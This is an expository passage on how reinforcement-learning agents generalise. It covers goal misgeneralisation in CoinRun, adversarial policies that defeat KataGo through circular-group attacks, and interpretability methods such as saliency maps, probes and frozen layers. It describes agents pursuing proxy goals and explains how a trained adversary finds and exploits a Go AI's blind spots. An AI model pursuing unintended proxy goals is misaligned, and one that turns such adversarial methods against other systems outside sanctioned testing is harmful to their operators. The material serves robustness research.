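The last column reproduces the blocking effect. Training on the ring has already raised the value of red, so a red cross starts closer to its final value of 1.43 and the second stage adds less. With the fitted S, training on rings also reduces the value of crosses. The red ring ends up worth 1.90, so the model predicts that the agent will still somewhat prefer this old goal to the red cross it has just trained on.

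Across all the agents, the model correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often in 87.7 per cent of cases, again excluding near-ties. This fell to 79.0 per cent when Brown and Young left out episodes in which the agent reached neither object. A version based only on the last stage of training was right in 77.3 per cent of cases with those episodes and 71.7 per cent without them. These figures come from agents that Brown and Young also used to fit the model, but its average error was almost as low on held-out agents. The model also made useful predictions about two-stage agents when fitted only to single-stage ones.

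A version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well as the full model, with 87.1 and 78.6 per cent. So the predictions are good evidence that earlier training matters, but weak evidence for the model's explanation of why order matters. Brown and Young also trained only one agent for each training history. With so many related histories, one unusual seed is unlikely to have produced the overall patterns, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results suggest that an individual agent could easily depart from those patterns.

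### Skill and goal are separate questions

The CoinRun agent's ability to avoid enemies and cross obstacles generalizes to levels where the coin has moved, but the goal it pursues there is still a shortcut. Calling the agent's learning simply general or narrow would therefore be misleading, and we have to assess its skill and its goal separately. A single score combines the two, so an agent that can't jump and one that jumps perfectly but ignores the coin may both score badly, even though they need different further training.

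The test also does not show whether the agent's network encodes the coin's position at all. Researchers have since helped to answer this kind of question by examining the internal channels of an agent trained to find cheese near the corner of a maze.

The preferred cue can also be hard to describe. The CoinRun agent seemed to be heading for the end wall until Koch and colleagues let it run through the wall, and the preference for yellow turned out to depend partly on colour channels and vanishing lines. Separating two cues shows which one the behaviour goes with, but that cue may coincide with something else that the researcher hasn't separated.

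A common objection to these experiments is that the agents made no mistake. If the coin was at the right-hand end of every training level, "go right" explained the reward as well as "get the coin", and only the designer knew which was intended. Some AI safety researchers dislike the word "misgeneralisation" because it suggests that the training data had one natural generalisation and the agent missed it. Koch and colleagues concede that it may seem unreasonable to expect the agent to pick out the coin. They reply that this ambiguity is what makes the problem hard, because realistic environments are also likely to contain cues that coincide with reward in training but not later.

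The reply is right that when two cues always coincide in training, a cue-conflict test can't show that the agent learned badly from its data or that its network can't learn the intended goal. Agents trained with the coin in the last fifth of the level learned that goal without difficulty. Armstrong and colleagues resolved the ambiguity differently, using a proprietary method that also drew on unrewarded images from the altered levels. The method produced two guesses about what the reward was for, and a person chose between them. After further training on the chosen guess, the agent collected the coin in 71.7 per cent of levels, against 59.1 per cent for the ordinary agent.

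But a policy relies on the same cue whether or not the agent is at fault. If it heads right, it will miss the coin just as often whether training gave no evidence against doing so or the agent learned badly. The reply also doesn't cover cases where training did include some evidence against the behavior. The agent that hoarded shields had such evidence, and so did the CoinRun agents that still ran past the coin after training in which it sometimes moved.

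These examples don't show how often goal misgeneralisation happens when researchers aren't trying to cause it. Shah and colleagues say that many of theirs were designed to produce it, and so are weak evidence of how likely it is in practice. They found the agent that followed its partner by accident, but one case isn't enough to estimate a rate. They suggest taking features that never varied in training, changing them one at a time, and counting how many changes lead an agent to pursue the wrong goal.

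## Searching for failures with a trained opponent: the case of Go

Freezing a paddle or moving a coin tests only for weaknesses that a researcher already suspects. In a competitive game, researchers can instead stop updating the agent and train a second one solely to beat it. They call the first agent the victim, the second the adversary, and the adversary's learned strategy an adversarial policy. The adversary must follow the rules from the normal starting position, so any failure it finds can occur in real play, unlike failures in the unreachable states of the Amidar tests.

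The best-known case is *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), in which Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go.

### How to train the adversary

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and each tries to control more of the board. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the whole group. A group is alive if the opponent can't capture it, and much of the skill in Go lies in judging which groups are alive.

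KataGo's neural network assigns a probability to each possible move and estimates the chance of winning. A search procedure then plays out promising continuations and uses the network to evaluate them. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its network alone plays about as well as a top-100 European player, and when KataGo searches 4,096 positions per move, it is much stronger than any human.

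Wang and colleagues' adversary used similar methods but began with random weights. It learned only from its own moves, since learning from KataGo's would have taught it to imitate KataGo. When searching ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query that network on any position but had no access to the weights. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones as it began to win.

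An adversary could also win by being the better player, which would reveal no particular weakness in its opponent. Wang and colleagues ruled this out by letting the public play their adversary on a Go server, where it ranked as a novice over more than 2,300 games. Even weak amateurs beat it, although it beats KataGo, which beats strong amateurs.

Training an opponent to find failures works less well when the players' interests are not directly opposed. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes a coin-collecting game in which an ordinary adversary reduced every victim's reward to zero by collecting no coins itself, so we learn nothing about the victim from the result. Training an opponent also takes a lot of computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents a method that needs less, MADRID, which searches directly for situations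 where an agent fails.

### The circular group

When KataGo played without search, the first adversary led it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games.

They trained another adversary against the corrected version, and it found a more serious weakness. The adversary builds a small group inside KataGo's territory, and KataGo surrounds it with stones that form a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring and gradually fills its liberties. KataGo plays elsewhere until it can no longer save the ring, and it loses the game because it loses so many stones. In one game, KataGo could have saved its ring at any time before move 189 with a move that a player with a few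 months' experience might have found.

The adversary searched 600 positions per move in these matches:

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The first two rows are for KataGo with the passing rule. Without the rule, it lost 97.3 per cent of games at 4,096 positions. The last figure in the table has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, but KataGo was spending far longer on each move than is practical, more than an hour on good home hardware.

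More search helps KataGo avoid some of these losses, but not all of them. Wang and colleagues took ten board positions in which KataGo, searching 1,600 positions per move, had missed its last chance to win. When it searched 500,000, it found a winning move in eight of the ten. But in five board positions from games in which KataGo had searched a million, it still chose a losing move after searching a billion.

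KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of a game it went on to lose. The estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture, so it gave no more warning than the value estimates in Amidar.

Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong amateur player, learned the strategy from the adversary's games. Playing without a computer's help, Pelrine won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and once won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero, a Go program related to the chess network Leela. Without retraining, the adversary won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against another program, ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but a novice should win practically no games against either. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists three more programs that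 lose to circular attacks, so the weakness is not an accident of one training run.

### Two positions that differ by one stone

To see where the misjudgement arises, Wang and colleagues made pairs of nearly identical positions, one with a complete ring and the other with a broken one. In a pair from a real game, they broke the ring by switching the colour of a single stone. This changed the score by at most one point and left the best moves, the liberty counts and the fate of every group the same. Many versions of KataGo nevertheless evaluated the two positions very differently.

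Each layer of the network has 256 channels, and each channel is a map with one value for every point on the board. The activity for the two positions was fairly similar at layer 25, but at layer 26 two or three channels differed across the entire board. The same channels stood out in two other pairs of positions, one of them built by hand. They did not stand out in a control pair, where the ring was already broken and Wang and colleagues moved an irrelevant stone.

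The network therefore seems to detect whether a ring is complete, and its evaluation of the position changes when it should not. The one-stone pairs show this dependence directly. The activations are weaker evidence about its cause, because nobody altered those channels to see whether the evaluation would change. Wang and colleagues also compared the original network with one trained on circular groups. The two networks already differed clearly several layers before layer 26, so those channels may only reflect an earlier mistake.

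David Wu, who created KataGo, proposed a mechanism in comments on the 2023 post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network is convolutional, which means that each layer mainly combines information from neighbouring points. It could count a group's liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone. For an invented example, take a ring of 16 stones with 4 liberties, and suppose each layer passes the total one stone clockwise:

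1. If an enemy stone replaces one of the 16 that has no liberties, the ring becomes a line. The total starts at one end and stops at the other, having reached 4.
2. In a complete ring, the total has nowhere to stop. It reaches 4 after 16 layers and 8 after 32, because nothing in it records which stones it has already visited.

The network then evaluates the ring as if it had twice its actual number of liberties. To count each liberty once, the network would have to track which parts of the ring it had already counted, and self-play provided little training pressure to learn that. Wu estimated that large rings whose survival is in doubt occur in fewer than 1 game in 1,000. Wu also found that breaking the ring often corrected KataGo's evaluation even when the inner group remained surrounded.

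One difficulty for this account is that KataGo's input already includes liberty counts computed by ordinary code. Either the network gives those counts too little weight, or it misjudges something else about the group. In a March 2026 interview with Go Magic, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says people are still not sure why networks make this mistake. He also mentions a different rule of thumb for deciding whether an enclosed empty point really protects a group, which works for ordinary groups but fails for some rings.

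### Repairs and renewed attacks

In December 2022, Wu began starting about 0.08 per cent of KataGo's training games from positions with circular groups. By May 2023, the original adversary could not win any of 400 games against a KataGo network that used search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47 per cent of games against the same network searching 4,096 positions per move, still by capturing circular groups.

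Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two defences of their own. One was nine rounds of training in which the victim and the adversary took turns to improve. The other replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, a design in which distant parts of the board can exchange information directly. These are the results of the strongest circular attack on each network:

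| Network | Adversary's wins, 4,096 positions per move | Adversary's wins, 65,536 positions per move | Adversary's training cost, as a share of the victim's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, before repair | 97% | – | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 47% | – | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | – | 78% | 467% |

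The transformer's result is evidence against the idea that convolution alone causes the weakness. This network was weaker than KataGo and had much less training, which is why the adversary took more compute to train than its victim. But even the original adversary, which had never played against a transformer, beat it in 2.5 per cent of games at 512 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues report that a hybrid of the two designs, from *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), was more robust but still vulnerable.

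During the nine rounds, each new victim quickly learned to beat the adversary it trained against, usually in more than 95 per cent of games. The next adversary then varied the size or position of the ring, or the shape of the group inside it. People barely notice these differences, but the victims' representations "do not appear to generalize smoothly" across them. The training also weakened the network, which by the end lost 66 per cent of its games to the unrepaired KataGo of 2022.

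Tseng and colleagues also trained a new adversary against that final network. It won 81 per cent of games at 512 positions per move but only 4 per cent at 4,096, where further training stopped helping. Yet another adversary won 59 per cent of games at 4,096, so the network was still vulnerable there. One adversary's failure therefore doesn't show that a network is safe, because the search for a weakness may have got stuck.

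Another adversary found a flaw unrelated to rings. It led KataGo's December 2023 network to give away two stones for no benefit, in a situation where the rule against repeating a board position prevented KataGo from recapturing. The adversary won 91 per cent of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but did less well when KataGo searched more deeply.

In the Go Magic interview, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions that used to cause it problems, because of the added examples, but that some rare configurations still defeat it. He considers the weakness unsolved as a research problem. His assessment is not comparable to a win rate, because an adversary would look for those rare configurations. KataGo released transformer networks in 2026. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* reports that they misread complicated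 fights less often, but gives no results for circular groups. The attack on the May 2024 network remains better evidence of what a determined opponent can do, though it may not apply to the new networks.

### A missing concept or a rare flaw

These results could mean that KataGo never learned what makes a group alive and relies on many separate patterns that happen to cover ordinary games. Alternatively, it may have learned a general way of judging groups that fails when a group forms a large ring.

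The original weakness fits the second reading better. Changing one stone can switch the error on or off, and Pelrine used a single description of the flaw to win from many different positions. If the channels at layer 26 respond to whether a ring is complete, Tseng and colleagues go too far in saying that Go programs "fail to represent" circular shapes. The network may detect the ring, or some effect of it, but evaluate safety incorrectly.

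The failed repairs are weaker evidence for the first reading than they seem, because they mostly show what KataGo learned from the extra training. A network that had corrected one general mistake should cope with a slightly different ring, but KataGo could have kept its faulty method of judging groups and added exceptions for the rings it practised on, if exceptions were easier to learn than a better method.

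A more direct experiment would use the original network, before any repair. Researchers could collect large groups without rings that are as rare in self-play as the circular ones and as easy for people to judge. They could then vary the size, location and liberties of both kinds of group and compare KataGo's evaluations with the correct results. If KataGo misjudged only the rings, the second reading would be right. If it misjudged both kinds about equally often, its judgement would depend on familiarity, as in the first reading.

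There is a little evidence that KataGo makes errors in positions without rings. Wang and colleagues built an artificial position that Black can always win by answering each threat in an obvious way, yet KataGo lost 40 per cent of games as Black against itself. They suspect that the difficulty is replying correctly many times in a row, which is different from misjudging an unfamiliar group. Wu told Go Magic that KataGo badly misjudged a famous 18th-century problem with an extremely unusual fight between groups. But people have struggled with that problem for centuries, so it would not meet the requirement that the groups be easy to judge.

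Whichever reading is right, an adversary's win rate measures how reliably an opponent can steer KataGo into positions it misevaluates, not how often such positions arise in ordinary games. Suppose KataGo misevaluated every large ring, and such rings appeared in 1 ordinary game in 1,000. Correcting the flaw could then raise its win rate against ordinary opponents by at most 0.1 percentage points. Yet the adversary wins 97 per cent of its games against the uncorrected network, because it creates a ring in almost every game.

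## Reading a trained network without changing it: saliency maps, probes and frozen layers

The experiments with the frozen paddle, the moved coin and the trained Go opponent test what a network has learned by observing its actions. Researchers can also examine the network directly. They can mark which parts of the screen affect its output, try to read a variable such as the ball's position from its activity, or freeze its early layers and test whether new later layers can learn another task from them. These methods mostly show what information is available in a network, and are weaker evidence of what information the policy uses.

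### How a saliency map is made

A saliency map is a heat map laid over the agent's screen, brightest where the network's output depends most on the image. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made their maps by perturbation. They blurred a small patch of the current frame, ran the network again and measured how far its output moved:

S(i, j) = ½ · ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

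Here, I is the frame, I′ is the same frame with a blur around pixel (i, j), and π gives the raw score for each action, before the network converts the scores into probabilities. The double bars mean the length of the list of differences. Blurring at every fifth pixel in each direction of an 80 × 80 frame takes 256 runs of the network. Replacing π with the value estimate gives a second map.

Suppose the raw scores for up, stay and down are 2, 0.5 and −1. If blurring the ball changes them to 1, 0.5 and 0, the ball's saliency is ½ × (1² + 0² + 1²) = 1. If blurring the scoreboard only lowers the score for up to 1.9, the scoreboard's saliency is 0.005. But the measure can mislead. If blurring another region raised all three scores by 1, that region's saliency would be 1.5, more than the ball's, but the action probabilities would stay the same because they depend only on the differences between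 scores.

Gradient maps, also called Jacobian maps, use derivatives instead of blurring. For each pixel x, they show ∂f/∂x, which is how fast the output f would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. A single backward pass through the network computes all these derivatives. But the small changes with the largest effect on the output often correspond to nothing that could happen in the game, and Greydanus and colleagues found the resulting maps hard to interpret. The derivative can also be zero at pixels that are vital to the output. If the network already detects the ball with certainty, brightening the ball slightly makes no difference, although removing it would.

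### Finding a shortcut with a map

Saliency maps can reveal a shortcut that isn't visible in an agent's behaviour. Greydanus and colleagues added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of the screen in three Atari games. For some networks, the pixels showed which action a strong agent would take, and for others they were random. Both groups learned to imitate the strong agent and reached human-level scores. The researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching them play, but the maps showed that the first group depended on the hints.

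They also showed 31 students videos of one network of each kind playing Breakout. Without saliency maps, 48 per cent of the students thought the network that used the hints had the more robust strategy, and 35 per cent chose the other one. With the maps, 26 per cent chose the network that used the hints and 58 per cent chose the other.

In this test the researchers knew what the shortcut was, and it appeared in a separate part of the screen. Saliency maps are harder to interpret in ordinary games. Greydanus and colleagues studied a Pong agent that often won with a shot the opponent couldn't return. While the agent was preparing this shot, the map highlighted the agent's paddle and almost nothing else, not even the ball. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that worked against a predictable opponent. But the agent had a memory, and they blurred only the current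 frame. An agent that had been tracking the ball could have worked out the ball's position from earlier frames, so blurring it once might not have had much effect.

Saliency maps can also lead to the opposite error, making an agent that relies on a narrow feature look sound. For the Pong agents that depended on the opponent's paddle, the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which suggested sensible play.

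### Testing claims drawn from maps

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers used saliency maps. They found 46 claims about agents in 11 papers. Forty of the claims used a map to explain the agent's behaviour, but only three came with more direct experimental evidence.

They then tested three such claims in rebuilt versions of Breakout and Amidar in which they could edit the game's state. Editing the state avoids a weakness of blurring, which produces images the game could never display.

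Saliency maps have been used to claim that Breakout agents learn to aim at tunnels, the gaps through which a ball can reach the top of the brick wall. The maps often highlight a tunnel, and if they do so because the agent is aiming at it, they should still highlight the tunnel when it moves. Atrey and colleagues tested this by shifting the bricks sideways. The tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right, and moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the original pattern. The highlighting therefore depended on the tunnel's location as well as its presence. This undermines the map as evidence for aiming, but it doesn't prove that the agent wasn't aiming, because the test measured saliency and not where the ball went.

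In Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player. Atrey and colleagues held the score fixed, made it count down, reset it every few steps or replaced it with random numbers. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, so the score did matter, as the saliency map suggested. But the score's saliency hardly changed, and differences in saliency were at most weakly correlated with differences in reward (0.04 to 0.27), so the maps alone could not have shown which changes would harm the agent's performance.

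The third claim was that the agent watches for nearby enemies, because enemies seemed to light up in the saliency maps as they approached. Over 1,000 frames, the correlations between an enemy's distance and its saliency were weak, some positive and some negative. When the researchers moved the enemies closer or further away, the correlations were all close to zero, between −0.07 and 0.04.

Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to suggest hypotheses, then testing them by changing the game. *Analysing deep reinforcement learning agents trained with domain randomisation* (2020) reached a similar view in work on simulated robots, where impressions from the maps did not always agree with quantitative measures, even with an improved saliency method.

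### Interpretable features and varied levels

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, looked inside the network as well as at the screen. They trained a PPO agent on an unlimited supply of CoinRun levels and asked how much each unit in a middle layer contributed to the value estimate. Their method, integrated gradients, avoids the problem of derivatives that vanish. It adds up the derivative as the layer's activity rises from zero to its actual level:

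contribution = a · ∫₀¹ F′(αa) dα

Here a is a unit's activity and F(a) is the value estimate. Suppose F rises by the same amount as a until a reaches 1, then stays flat, and the unit's activity is 3. The derivative at 3 is zero, so a plain gradient assigns the unit a contribution of zero. Along the path from 0 to 3, the derivative is 1 for the first third and 0 afterwards, so its average is ⅓. The contribution is therefore 3 × ⅓ = 1, which is how much the unit raised the estimate.

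Hilton and colleagues then grouped units that tended to contribute together. Several groups corresponded to objects, such as coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left. These groups helped explain some of the agent's mistakes. For example, the estimated chance of success rose from 95 to 98 per cent for a single step because the network mistook a curved shape in the background for a coin.

To check their interpretation, the researchers edited the network's weights so that later layers no longer received the buzzsaw feature. Deaths from buzzsaws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 per cent of levels, while other failures hardly changed, so the network had been using the feature. When they left the weights alone and made the buzzsaws invisible instead, deaths from buzzsaws rose further, to 32.2 per cent of levels, so the network must also have had other ways of detecting them.

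They could find features like these only in agents that had trained on many levels. This led them to propose the diversity hypothesis, which holds that interpretable features tend to arise if, and only if, the training levels are varied enough in the relevant respect. They trained two agents on each of seven numbers of levels, and two researchers judged how many of each agent's features made sense. Averaging over agents and judges gives these percentages:

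| Training levels | Held-out levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0 | 20.0 |
| 300 | 67.3 | 12.8 |
| 1,000 | 74.2 | 14.4 |
| 3,000 | 90.1 | 35.0 |
| 10,000 | 97.5 | 68.1 |
| 30,000 | 98.8 | 84.7 |
| 100,000 | 99.3 | 83.8 |

Every agent completed more than 99 per cent of its training levels. In the agent trained on 100 levels, the features seemed to respond mainly to irrelevant background objects, and the value estimate rose smoothly, as if the agent had memorised how long each level took.

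The trend is large, but the judgements were subjective, and those for agents trained on 100 levels ranged from 4 to 53 per cent. The judges could also sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on, and they stopped judging once they thought the trend was clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

Even when we interpret a feature correctly, it need not be part of the intended goal. CoinRun varies the layout of its levels but always puts the coin at the end, near a long wall. Hilton and colleagues point out that if the value estimate should rise by 2 points when the end comes into view, the network could add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both work equally well in training. If we find a clear coin detector, we therefore know that the network recognises coins, but not what the agent would do if the coin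 were somewhere else.

### How a probe works

Whereas a saliency map starts from the network's output, a probe starts from a variable that the researcher has chosen. The researcher records the activity of a frozen network in many situations, along with the true value of the variable, and trains a small model to predict one from the other. A linear probe has the form

ŷ = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

where the h's are the activities of the network's units, ŷ is the prediction, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. Ridge regression, a common way of training such a probe, minimises the squared errors plus a penalty for large weights.

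As an invented example, suppose a layer has two units and training has produced the probe ŷ = 30h₁ − 10h₂ + 20 for the height of the ball. We test it on four new frames:

| h₁ | h₂ | Predicted height | True height | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| 2.0 | 1.5 | 65 | 60 | 5 |
| 3.0 | 1.5 | 95 | 100 | −5 |
| 4.5 | 2.0 | 135 | 140 | −5 |

The usual score is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the mean)

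The squared errors add up to 4 × 25 = 100. The true heights have a mean of 80, and their squared distances from it add up to 8,000, so R² = 1 − 100/8,000 = 0.9875. A probe that always predicted the mean would score 0, and a worse one would score below 0.

### Three controls

A high probe score means little until we know what the same probe would achieve without the trained network. Running the probe on the raw screen shows whether the network has made the variable easier to read. Running it on an untrained network of the same design shows how much of the score comes from the design alone, since even random layers can preserve much of the screen's information. A third control shuffles the labels, so that each frame is paired with the ball position from another frame. The probe then has nothing real to learn, so a good score would point to a fault in the test.

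Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, used all three controls on IRIS and DIAMOND. These networks are world models in a literal sense. They are learned simulators that predict the next frame of a game, and agents can practise inside them, but they don't choose actions themselves. IRIS compresses each frame into 16 symbols and predicts the symbols that come next, while DIAMOND produces a frame by gradually removing noise from an image. Zhang trained linear probes on 10,000 frames of Breakout. These are the R² scores, using each simulator's best layer:

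| Source of the activity | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 | −0.52 |
| Untrained network | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The near-perfect results for the paddle and the score don't show what the simulators learned, because the probe does just as well on raw pixels. Only the ball's position became easier to read, and the comparison probably exaggerates that difference. A probe should score about 0 on shuffled labels, but these controls score far below that, which suggests that the probes were overfitting their training frames. A stronger penalty on large weights might have raised the control scores.

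The choice of probe also matters. In one of DIAMOND's later layers, a linear probe for the ball's horizontal position scored −0.27 and a small neural network scored 0.91. Someone using only the linear probe would have concluded that the layer no longer encoded the ball's position.

In Pong, the linear probes scored 0.97 for the ball's position in IRIS and 0.98 in DIAMOND. Zhang suggests that Pong is easier because there is less on the screen. The opponent's paddle may also have helped, because its height correlates with the ball's at more than 0.99 in ordinary play. A probe that detected only the paddle could therefore reach an R² of about 0.98 for the ball's height. To rule this out, we would have to test the probe on frames where the paddle's height doesn't follow the ball's.

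Zhang also shifted IRIS's activity along the directions the probes had found. Larger shifts changed the predicted frames more, with correlations of at least 0.96, and Zhang concludes that the simulator uses these representations. However, a larger shift in almost any direction would probably change the prediction more. A more convincing test would compare these shifts with shifts of the same size in random directions, as Allchin did with the hidden machines, and check whether the predicted ball moved in the expected direction.

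### A perfect probe for a variable the agent ignores

A small example shows how a probe can succeed on a variable that plays no part in the agent's decisions. Take the agent in the corridor that follows the lamp, and write −1 for left and +1 for right. Suppose its network has two units:

h₁ = lamp + food
h₂ = lamp − food

The agent turns right if h₁ + h₂ is positive and left if it is negative. The food's value cancels out of this sum, leaving twice the lamp's value. But a probe that computes (h₁ − h₂)/2 recovers the side of the food every time. With the food on the left and the lamp on the right, h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 2. The probe gives −1, which correctly indicates left, but the agent's sum is 2, so it turns right, away from the food.

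Both units respond to the food here, so recording them one at a time would not reveal the problem either. The probe has its own weights, which need not resemble those the rest of the network uses.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) made the most extensive use of probes on an agent trained by reward. AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself, so it could not have picked up human ideas from human games. The researchers took a wide range of concepts from conventional chess programs, such as mobility (how freely the pieces can move) and king safety. They trained linear probes for these concepts at every stage of the network and at many points during training. The probes were sparse, meaning each could rely on only a small share of the network's activity.

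The comparison with raw input is especially useful in chess. The balance of material is a linear function of the pieces on the board, since it is calculated by adding 9 for each queen, 5 for each rook and so on, but mobility isn't linear, because whether a bishop can move along a diagonal depends on which pieces block it. McGrath and colleagues found that they could predict many concepts more accurately from AlphaZero's internal activity than from its input, so the network must have computed something relevant to them. But the match was usually incomplete, and the network's version of a concept may differ from the human one.

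Many of the concepts became readable at about the same time, early in training, when AlphaZero's choice of moves was also changing rapidly. A second training run developed in much the same way. The researchers also tried to predict AlphaZero's value estimate from the human concepts. Material was the main predictor early on, and mobility and king safety became important only later.

These results make it likely that AlphaZero's play is related to the concepts, but McGrath and colleagues say that their probes measure correlation, not causation. A concept could become readable when play improves because the network has begun to use that concept, or because the network has begun to compute something else that varies with it.

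Probes also find only the concepts that researchers think to test for. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) instead extracted concepts from AlphaZero without human labels. The researchers kept the concepts that they could teach to another AI system and that were novel compared with human games. They then gave four leading grandmasters puzzles based on these concepts, to see whether people could understand and apply them.

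### When training puts the variable there

Sometimes a probe succeeds because the researchers trained the network to encode the variable. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) built ForageWorld, where an agent has to find food and water, sleep and avoid predators. The agent sees only a small area around itself in an arena of up to 96 × 96 squares. Their PPO agents had a memory but no component for predicting the results of their actions. The agents explored each new arena in widening loops and later returned directly to places where they had found food.

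Linear probes trained on an agent's memory could decode its position relative to its starting point, including its position 50 to 100 steps in the past or future. Simmons-Edler and colleagues take this as evidence that memory and planning emerged without a world model.

But the agents also had an auxiliary objective, a second task trained alongside the reward. The task was estimating their own position, and training penalised the squared error. When the researchers removed this objective, the probes no longer did better than chance. The readable map of positions therefore came from the extra task, not from reward alone, though agents trained without it may still have encoded position in a way that a linear probe can't read. Those agents did worse in large arenas but not in small ones, so tracking position in this form seems to help only when there is a lot of ground to cover.

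A probe's success at predicting an agent's future position is also weak evidence of planning. The agents regularly returned to their starting point, so a probe could use an agent's present position to predict that an agent far to the east would later be further west, even if the agent had no plan.

Liu and Borisyuk (2024), in *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguished the effect of seeing something often from the effect of learning to use it. Their agents navigated a maze with a pink landmark wall, which was missing in some episodes, opening a shortcut. Agents that saw the wall more often encoded it better at first, but the strongest encoding eventually appeared in agents that had learned to use it to choose a route. The encoding of location was stable before the agents' strategies had fully developed. Using a variable may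 therefore strengthen its encoding, but a stable encoding can exist well before the agent makes full use of it.

### Freezing the early layers

Researchers can also test what a network has learned by reusing its layers. They train an agent on one task, freeze its layers up to a chosen depth, replace the later layers with untrained ones and train only these on a new task. If the new agent learns faster than one trained from scratch, the frozen layers contain something reusable. This test is more demanding than a probe because the information must be in a form that lets the new layers learn good actions from reward. Witty and colleagues ran a version of this test on Amidar and found that agents that coped better with altered games did not consistently have more reusable early layers.

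Wang, Miahi and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, applied the test on a large scale. Their DQN agents saw a small picture of a 15-by-15 maze and learned to reach a goal that the picture didn't show. The researchers trained 30 kinds of agent five times each, which gave 150 sets of frozen layers. They tested each set on all 173 possible goal positions, or 25,950 combinations in total.

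They compared the results with three baselines: an agent that learned the new task from scratch, one whose frozen layers had random weights, and one that fed the picture straight into the later layers. Only the comparison with learning from scratch can show that the earlier training saved time. The other two check whether the frozen layers were useful.

When the goal in a small maze moved but the walls and controls stayed the same, ordinary networks built from standard units called ReLUs did worse on average with frozen layers than when they learned from scratch. The frozen layers worked well when the new goal was close to the old one and badly when it was far away. Some auxiliary tasks helped, such as learning to reach several other points in the maze, but none made the ReLU layers useful for distant goals.

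Changing the type of unit made more difference than any auxiliary task. Wang and colleagues tried units that sort each number into one of 20 bins, so most outputs are zero at any moment. Almost all networks with these units transferred well to both close and distant goals. The new later layers also had to be nonlinear. With only a linear readout, no frozen layers did better than learning from scratch. The agent's position was visible in every picture, so these failures were due to how the information was arranged rather than to missing information.

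### Six properties of a representation

Wang and colleagues then asked what the reusable layers had in common. They measured six properties, scaled so that larger numbers mean more of the property:

| Property | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Complexity reduction | How gently the value estimate changes as the frozen layers' activity changes, so that later layers have less to work out |
| Dynamics awareness | How much closer the activity for one state is to that for the next state than to that for a random state |
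| Diversity | How well the activity distinguishes states that have similar values |
| Orthogonality | How little the patterns of activity for different states overlap |
| Sparsity | The share of units that are at zero |
| Non-interference | How little training on some states worsens the value estimates for others |

For example, if the network's activity for a state is on average 8 units from its activity for a random state and 2 units from its activity for the next state, dynamics awareness is (8 − 2)/8 = 0.75. Diversity matters because an agent trained on one goal gains little from distinguishing two places equally far from that goal. If the frozen layers treat these places alike, later layers can't learn that one of them is much closer to a new goal.

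The most reusable layers had high complexity reduction, fairly high dynamics awareness and moderate orthogonality and sparsity. Ordinary ReLU networks did clearly worse when complexity reduction or diversity was low. The best layers were never at the extreme of any property, so an agent designer can't simply maximise one of these measures. These are correlations across networks that differed in other ways, so they don't show that changing a property would improve transfer.

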